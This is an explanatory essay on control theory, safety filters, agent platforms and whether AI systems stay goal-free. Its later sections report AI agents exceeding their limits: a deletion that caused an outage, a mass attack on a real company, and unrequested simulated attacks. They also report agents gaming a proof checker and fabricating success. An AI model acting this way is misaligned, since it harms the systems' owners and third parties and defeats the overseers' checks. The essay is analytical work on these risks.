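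Suppose the wind always pushes a boat to the left, and the helmsman steers right nine times in ten and straight ahead otherwise. The boat stays on course 90% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If the helmsman always steers right, the entropy falls to zero. The proof generalizes this step. Whenever a regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability toward the more common outcome lowers the entropy. If the responses all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the rest.

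This kind of model may contain no information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that *h* may give the same response to every event. For example, if the boat ran on rails, doing nothing would be optimal in any wind. The measure of success is also odd, because a helmsman who always hits the same rock produces zero entropy. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby themselves note that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

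In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but it uses a different idea of a model. If a regulator keeps a system within a set of good states, an observer can consistently describe the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the description, and the beliefs may be trivial. Like the scores for goal-directedness, this result is partly about how people can describe a system.

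The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is more practical. As Wonham (2018) summarizes it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, a controller that responds to error can remove the error completely only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to follow or cancel.

The copy can be very small. Let *x* be how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, *u* the heating, and *d* the effect of an open window:

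x' = u + d

Suppose the window cools the room by 2 degrees an hour, so d = −2. A controller that uses u = −4x leaves the room half a degree too cold, because only an error makes it produce heat. Now give it a stored number *w* and let

u = −4x − w, where w' = 2x

While the room is too cold, *x* is negative and *w* falls, which adds heat. This continues until *x* = 0 and *w* = −2. The stored number is the whole internal model. At that point it equals *d* and cancels it exactly, and it stays constant, as the window's effect does.

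If the weather keeps getting colder, so that the window's effect grows by 1 degree an hour every hour, *w* has to keep falling by 1 an hour. That requires x = −0.5, so the room again stays half a degree too cold. To remove this error, the controller would need a second stored number for the growth. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, the principle concerns perfect regulation for a given class of signals, and a new kind of disturbance may fall outside the class.

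The principle also makes two restrictive assumptions, that the controller already succeeds and that it can't influence its environment, as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra and the controlled system to an attentive but passive audience. A power grid's customers respond to prices and blackouts, and attackers study its defenses, so much of the difficulty of running a grid lies outside the principle. Wonham wrote that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and real problem-solving open.

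Neither theorem shows that a regulator must plan. The room controller satisfies the internal model principle by storing one number, and it never compares courses of action.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

An AI that serves requests would have to handle far more than one temperature. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals in the same environment.

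The paper defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in a sequence, and let δ (delta) be a limit on the failure rate. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

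Now take any action that has probability *P* of leading from one particular state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that handles long enough goals must have learned a good deal about the environment, even if it often fails.

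The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by going left and then having the door open at most 50 times in 100 presses, or by going right and then having it open more than 50 times. If the agent goes right, more than 50 is probably the likelier outcome. The observer then repeats the choice with other numbers in place of 50, and if the agent switches sides at about 70, *P* is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues call the list of such probabilities a world model, because anyone who has it can simulate the environment.

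In tests of a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's condition.

The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals must be met immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all such goals while its choices give no information about the probabilities. A useful component that only makes one-step decisions may therefore need no world model.

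The main theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of complete observation and extends the result to less general agents. But assuming fixed probabilities excludes the novel disturbances that make an open world difficult. Richens and Everitt addressed that case in 2024, proving that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

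So an AI that could keep a power grid stable through unfamiliar events would probably need a rich model of the grid and its surroundings. That model wouldn't give the AI a goal. In the theorem, the goal is an input, and the model is only a table of probabilities, with no preferences among outcomes. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. But they also note that an accurate model can be used to find good plans for any well-defined objective. A system with such a model is therefore easy to redirect to a new goal, whoever supplies it.

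### A filter that changes requests as little as possible

Safety filters use prediction without giving the system a target. A filter uses a model to check whether each requested action would break a limit and, if it would, replaces it with the closest action that wouldn't.

Let *x* be the water level in a reservoir, in meters, and let *u* be the rate at which an operator asks it to rise, in meters per hour. The model is

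x' = u

The level must never exceed 10, so the filter requires

u ≤ 10 − x

At x = 9, the filter cuts a request for u = 3 to u = 1. It leaves a request for 0.5 or a request to drain the reservoir unchanged. If the operator keeps asking for the fastest rise, the filter continuously recalculates the limit and the level climbs more and more slowly. It reaches 9.63 after one hour and 9.86 after two, but never 10. Virgo and colleagues would call the levels up to 10 a forward-closed set, meaning that once the system is in the set, its own dynamics keep it there.

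Among the values of *u* that satisfy the limit, the filter chooses the one that minimizes (u − requested u)². Critics are right that even this simple guard optimizes something, but its objective ranks actions only by how close they are to the request. It doesn't rank water levels, so it doesn't steer the reservoir toward any particular one. A level of 3 meters is as acceptable as 9, and if the operator asks for no change, the filter makes none.

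The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the engineers left out rain, which adds 0.5 meters an hour. If the operator keeps asking for the fastest rise, the filter lets the level settle at 10.5 meters. If the engineers know that rain never adds more than 0.5 meters an hour, they can tighten the rule to u ≤ 9.5 − x, which keeps the level below 10 meters again. A storm that added 2 meters an hour could still push the level to 11.5 meters.

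Sometimes no permitted action can preserve the invariant. Suppose the pumps can lower the level by at most 1 meter an hour, and a storm adds 3 meters an hour for two hours. The level rises by 4 meters even with the pumps at full power, so it must be at 6 meters or below when the storm begins to stay within the 10-meter limit. The engineers could keep it there all year, but that would leave much of the reservoir's capacity unused. Otherwise the filter has to forecast storms and drain water early, even if an operator wants a full reservoir for the summer. The filter would still have no preferred level, but it would overrule people more often, based on predictions they might dispute.

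A filter for a whole grid would also need a definition of "closest". With one pump, the smallest change is obvious. But if the power requested for a hospital and a factory together exceeds what a cable can carry, the filter could cut either supply, and minimizing the total change doesn't determine which. Somebody has to give the hospital more weight, just as an administrator has to set priorities for a scheduler.

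### Planning within one request

A filter can only edit actions that something else proposes. For a reservoir, an operator can propose the actions, but people hope that advanced AI will solve problems for which nobody has a proposal.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks such systems will be dangerous by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that if an AI accomplishes impressive feats, something must explain how it finds the actions to do so. He says only two explanations work in practice, one of which is that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. He adds that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms exist to find actions that maximize an objective "by any means available".

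New problems call for such a search. If you had to cut a hole in an ordinary sheet of paper and climb through it, and didn't know the trick, you couldn't rely on habit. You would imagine a cut, predict what the paper would look like, see that the hole was too small, and try another. This loop needs a way to propose plans, a model to predict their results, and a standard for judging those results.

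Language models instead get much of their ability by learning from human writing. The discussion under Byrnes's post includes a thought experiment about how long that could last. Someone seals AI systems in a box and opens it much later to find as much intellectual progress as human civilization made over centuries. Something in the box must have kept the good ideas and discarded the bad ones. The argument is that this selection has to depend on consequences to keep working, and that the influence of the original human writing would gradually fade.

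One reply is that the system would search, but only for some decisions. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue, one participant says there need not be "a single dial of consequentialism". A system could choose its chess moves by looking ahead and make other decisions differently. The other participant doubts that this would remain true of a system general enough to do research, and he expects such a system to rely more on planning.

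Designers could apply the reply to a power grid by asking a planner for tomorrow's schedule of power stations. The planner proposes a schedule, simulates the day, scores the cost and the risk of a blackout, and revises until it finds a good schedule. It then returns that schedule and stops. If another component carries the schedule out, as in Drexler's separation of planning from execution, the planner's search affects the grid only through its output. Staying on until next week would not help the planner with its task, just as staying on after the current game would not help a chess robot whose only goal is to win that game.

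This limits how long the planner pursues an objective but doesn't correct the objective. If the score doesn't penalize cutting off a village, the best-scoring schedule may cut one off, so someone or something still has to check the result.

The task "keep the grid stable" also never ends. An owner can turn it into daily requests, but a planner that looks one day ahead won't replace a transformer that will fail next year. People could handle the longer problems themselves or make separate requests about them. Byrnes's argument is strongest for work like the centuries of research in the box, where nobody is there to pose the next question, and weaker where people can keep dividing the work into requests that finish. How much weaker depends largely on how much ability they lose by dividing it.

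### Two failures at Amazon

Fixed rules can also fail when no system is searching for a way around them. A large example began late on October 19, 2025, when automated software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A component called the DNS Planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic, known as load balancers, and regularly writes a new list of which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. AWS calls each list a plan. Three copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, work independently to apply the plans. The failure arose among the Enactors:

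1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the time, but was now out of date.
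4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then in use, and every network address for DynamoDB's main regional address disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so the automation did not achieve eventually stable reconciliation, which Sun and colleagues require of a controller. Engineers had to repair the records by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

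Nothing in this sequence, including the Planner, compared courses of action or had a goal that an outage would serve. "Apply only newer plans" and "delete very old plans" are both sensible rules, but the system also needed the invariant "never delete the plan in use". That invariant depended on a check made only once, at the start of a process that usually finished quickly.

Other automatic rules then prolonged the trouble. The software that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-register so many at once that registrations expired before it finished, which created more work. Later, health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, and removed working equipment from service. Engineers restored normal operation partly by switching off an automatic response to failed health checks. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health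 checks fail. This limit works like a safety filter, but AWS announced it only after seeing the disturbance.

People disagree about the cause of a smaller AWS failure in December 2025. According to a Reuters summary published on February 20, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

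Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that the affected region was in mainland China and that Amazon considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* notes that the original story had already included Amazon's main defense.

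The two accounts of the December event are partly compatible, since an agent may have chosen to delete the environment and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of what the permissions allowed, but permissions don't determine how likely a tool is to choose deletion. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step, whereas an agent given an open-ended request can choose the step itself. Deleting and recreating is often a reasonable repair, and Kubernetes routinely replaces failed copies of programs. But it is a bad repair when customers need the system in the meantime, and an engineer might not think to tell the agent that they do.

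Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer can object to a harmful step that no written rule forbids, but only if they understand what the step will do, and the work has to wait for the review.

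## Whether a platform stays goal-free when agents run on it

The dispute over Amazon's December outage was about a platform, which set the permissions, and an agent that ran on it. An ordinary computer has the same two parts, a kernel and the programs that run on it. The kernel uses the same rules to give processor time to a tax program and to a program that sends spam. It checks each program's requests against its permissions, regardless of what the program is for.

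While the spam program runs, the computer as a whole sends spam, and the kernel contributes to every message by giving the program memory, scheduling it and passing its data to the network. The claim that an operating system has no goals is therefore about one layer of the machine. We can use it to predict how that layer will behave, but not what the machine will do to the people who receive its messages.

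The operating-system analogy is about the AI itself only if the AI is the kernel. Most engineers who compare AI with operating systems in 2026 think of the AI as a program that runs on top, so their analogy is only about the software underneath it.

### What a neutral platform gives an agent

An agent that has to keep an online shop profitable will find another supplier if one fails and respond if a rival cuts prices, so profits tend to recover. The kernel underneath does nothing about suppliers or prices. Under Flint's test, a system is optimizing if it returns to target states after a disturbance. By that test, the machine running the agent is an optimizing system, even though its kernel's memory protection still isn't one.

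The platform also gives the agent some of what Omohundro's chess robot had to secure for itself. Kubernetes replaces an agent that crashes, as it would any other program, and if the agent had saved its notes to disk, the new copy can continue from them. Kubernetes also replaces a misbehaving agent if an operator deletes it without changing the spec. Neither the agent nor the controller needs a drive to survive for this to happen.

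Resources can grow in the same way. The autoscaler's formula assumes that adding copies leaves the total load unchanged, but agents can find more work for themselves. If the target is 60% load and every copy runs at 90% however many there are, the autoscaler raises four copies to six, then nine, then 14, and stops only at the owner's maximum. Foster lists runaway consumption among the recurring failures of AI agents, and notes that the cost often becomes visible only after the agent has exceeded its budget.

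This is partly reassuring, because an agent that the platform restarts anyway has less to gain from copying itself elsewhere, and the owner still holds the spec. But a neutral platform makes whatever runs on it more persistent, including programs the owner doesn't want.

### Operating systems for agents

Several papers from 2026 propose an "agent operating system". *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes it as a software layer that manages the lifecycle, execution, coordination and governance of long-lived, "goal-directed agents", while its own behavior at the boundary with the outside world stays deterministic. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026), from IBM, defines it as infrastructure beneath the agents that enforces guarantees they can't provide for themselves. A second paper by Sharma and Shah, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026),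 divides the layer into one part that decides what may happen and on whose authority, and another that coordinates the approved work.

In all three definitions, the programs have the goals, which is nearly the reverse of the proposal that AI itself could work like an operating system. These engineers want a predictable layer underneath because they expect the programs running on it to pursue goals and make mistakes. Citing their work as support for AI without goals confuses the platform with the programs that run on it.

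Steinder and Franke's central safety idea resembles how a kernel handles requests. An agent's output is treated only as a proposal. If the agent proposes to delete a file or send a payment, a separate component checks the request against fixed permissions before another component carries it out. They conclude that safety is a property of the infrastructure and not of the model. This is convincing for limits on access, which a platform can enforce whatever the model is like, but much less convincing for what an agent does with the access it has.

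Sharma and Shah's second paper includes a rule that when an agent delegates work to another agent, the permissions it passes on must never exceed its own. This is an invariant, and Lamport's method proves it easily. If every delegation keeps or narrows the permissions, no agent in the chain can have more than the first one. But an agent can still leak information while following the rule. If a user lets an agent read the company's sales records and send email to colleagues, the agent could use both permissions exactly as granted and email the records to a colleague who isn't allowed to see them.

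To prevent that, the platform has to take into account what actions mean. A kernel handles a network write the same way whether the data is a birthday greeting or a confidential record. Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating system classifies actions by whether they can be undone, or requires higher authorization for irreversible ones. Sharma and Shah accept that some judgments, such as whether data is sensitive, may require a trained classifier that is sometimes wrong. The platform then applies the classifier's verdicts reliably, including any mistaken ones. If agents try to send 10,000 sensitive messages a day and the classifier misses one in a thousand, ten get out every day even though the enforcement works correctly.

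When a malicious web page redirects an agent, the kernel has nothing to block. As Foster notes, the agent uses its existing privileges for somebody else's purpose, without gaining new ones or touching another program's memory.

The system layer doesn't stay entirely free of goals in these designs either. A classical scheduler can share processor time equally without any data on what the programs are for. Sharma and Shah's agent scheduler has to optimize "goal progress" within policy, risk and budget limits. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100 a day, and one completes four subtasks per dollar while the other completes two. Splitting the money equally yields 300 subtasks. A scheduler that maximized the total would give everything to the first agent and get 400, whatever the subtasks were for. Sharma and Shah also list fairness among the scheduler's aims, so a real one would probably give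 the second agent some of the money, but it would no longer treat all programs alike.

Such a scheduler also needs a measure of progress. If it relies on agents' own reports, it will send money to the agents that report the most progress, and Steinder and Franke warn that capable agents under pressure may fabricate success. Sharma and Shah's second design goes further by having the platform respond when a result fails a check. The platform may retry, switch to another provider, send the work to another region, refer it to a person or give up. The platform, and not only the agent, therefore keeps a request going through setbacks, much as a Kubernetes controller does.

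These papers are proposals, not reports of long experience. The second explicitly makes no claim about performance, and Steinder and Franke describe open-source prototypes of only some of their components. The papers are good evidence of how engineers use the comparison, but weak evidence of how well such platforms will work in practice.

### Why users may prefer agents

An operating system doesn't require its owner to run agents, so a neutral platform could host only modest programs. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that owners will run agents anyway, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tool AIs.

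He argues against a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps and leave the second to people. By this distinction, the Kubernetes scheduler counts as an agent, since nobody approves its choice of machine before the program starts.

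Gwern's economic argument is that as an AI gets faster, the person checking its work accounts for a larger share of the total time. If an AI takes 54 minutes to do a piece of work and a person takes 6 minutes to check it, dropping the check would save 10% of the total time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the work takes about half a minute and the check still takes 6 minutes, so dropping it would save 92%.

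People who check a system's decisions may also stop improving them, and can make them worse if they understand less than the system does. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch errors. Later, the programs chose most of the moves and people picked among their suggestions. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

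Often users don't want advice. Gwern observes that people use a route planner because they want to arrive. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, similarly argues that a driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action, and that it sometimes has to avoid an accident in a split second.

His second and more original argument is about intelligence. A system that chooses its own data and computations can learn more from less. Suppose a machine works below some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees and fails above it. Locating the limit to within a degree would take on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if the system picks each test halfway between the highest temperature that worked and the lowest that failed. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels, from networks that choose which parts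 of an input to focus on to systems that choose their own training examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached a professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and is then just a tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is only about performance on the task. An owner who cares about unrequested actions may prefer a system that can't take them to an agent that has mostly learned not to.

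The argument from intelligence and the economic argument support different conclusions. Deciding which part of a sentence to concentrate on, or which experiment would be most informative, is a choice about computation. It can happen entirely within one request, and it doesn't give a system any stake in what happens afterward. So the argument from intelligence mostly shows that good tools will make many internal decisions, which Drexler can accept. The economic argument implies that AI will be put in charge of actions in the world, though Gwern admits that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down.

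Gwern points out that Google Maps doesn't steer any car, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Neither the software's designers nor any driver chose that effect, so separating advice from action doesn't make the whole system neutral. He also quotes a list by Jeff Dean of Google that gives places where learning could replace hand-written rules, including process scheduling, memory allocation and the size of TCP's window. If engineers follow that advice, learned decisions will be part of the operating system itself as well as the programs that run on it.

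### Where people can afford to wait

Drexler answers that the economic argument depends on the task. He proposes "open agencies" for consequential work that needs human guidance. AI systems would do much of the planning and implementation, with the work divided as in his flood-protection arrangement, where the city council picks the design.

Gwern's own arithmetic supports Drexler here. Suppose a bridge takes 12 months to design, 2 months of council decisions and 24 months to build. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the project takes a little over 26 months. Removing the council would save only about 8% of that, because construction takes 24 months whoever makes the decisions. The council also has more reason to keep the decision, because a mistake in a bridge is expensive and lasts for decades.

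This protects only the large decisions. Building a bridge involves thousands of choices about deliveries, crews and equipment, and nobody will bring them all to the council. Drexler would hand these choices to systems with limited budgets and permissions. His arrangement therefore also has agents running on a platform, and it depends on the platform to enforce those limits.

In large projects that don't have to wait for physical construction, people become the slow step sooner. Much of AI research, for example, happens on computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats the automation of AI research as one of the main routes to systems far beyond human ability, and says it has already begun. This counts against Drexler's earlier expectation. According to the Slate Star Codex review of his 2019 report, he thought that automating every part of AI research would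 be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, agree with Drexler that high ability doesn't strictly require agency. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive both in training and in use. They add that an agent that receives fewer corrections has to rely more on its own internal objectives, so an error in those objectives could have longer to take effect. Their case for autonomy is a forecast about incentives, mostly from people whose employer builds such systems, and they offer no measurements of how fast oversight is shrinking.

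Limiting a system to answering questions may not keep it goal-free. If developers train it to reduce its *future* prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the future more predictable, for instance by steering users toward easy questions. A system trained only to answer the present question well gains nothing from influencing the next one.

### Actions beyond the request in 2026

Both sides of this argument make assumptions about how systems trained to carry out requests behave when a task is hard. Two cases from 2026 provide some evidence.

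METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes a July test of the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 OpenAI agents. The agents should have had no contact with one another, but about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. In September, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Astra ran entirely in simulation and without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters.

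Drexler's description of current AI as having responsive agency fits both cases in that the agents were working on tasks people had given them. But a request mainly determines when a system starts and what it should achieve, and doesn't reliably limit how far the system will go to achieve it. On this evidence, developers can't assume that training a system on requests will keep it from exceeding them.

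The simulation figures count completed attacks, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from greater skill rather than more frequent attempts. The institute also ran the simulations without filters, one of the checks a platform would normally apply, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. The July case was a single event, but the target was real, and the isolation that failed was the kind of invariant an operating system is supposed to keep.

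Genewein and colleagues doubt that such events are isolated bugs. They describe a recurring pattern in which developers give a group of agents a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When ordinary approaches fail, the agents start to coordinate and look for other approaches, including wrong ones that the scorer can't detect.

In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organizers and finally staged a boycott. All the agents had the same assignment, so the assignment alone doesn't determine whether an agent will exceed it.

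Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. That may well work, but some of the platform's rules would then hold only because certain agents were disposed to enforce them, as the Sysop's rule against harm did. Genewein and colleagues note that designers would have to protect the enforcers against collusion and persuasion.

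These cases don't show whether the agents had lasting goals. METR concluded that the July attack seemed to be mainly a way to find out how the test's scorer worked, which would make it a means to the assigned task. In Soares's behavioral sense, the agents "wanted" to do well while the test lasted, but that may not have continued afterward.

Experimenters could use simulations to test whether a platform stays goal-free when agents run on it. They could withdraw a task halfway through and record whether the agent stops. They could then give the same agent an unrelated task, leaving its notes from the first one intact and an easy way to resume it. An agent that had overreached only to complete its assignment should ignore that opportunity. If it went back to the old task, the experimenters could repeat the test without the notes to find out whether the goal was in the model or in the files the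 platform kept for it.
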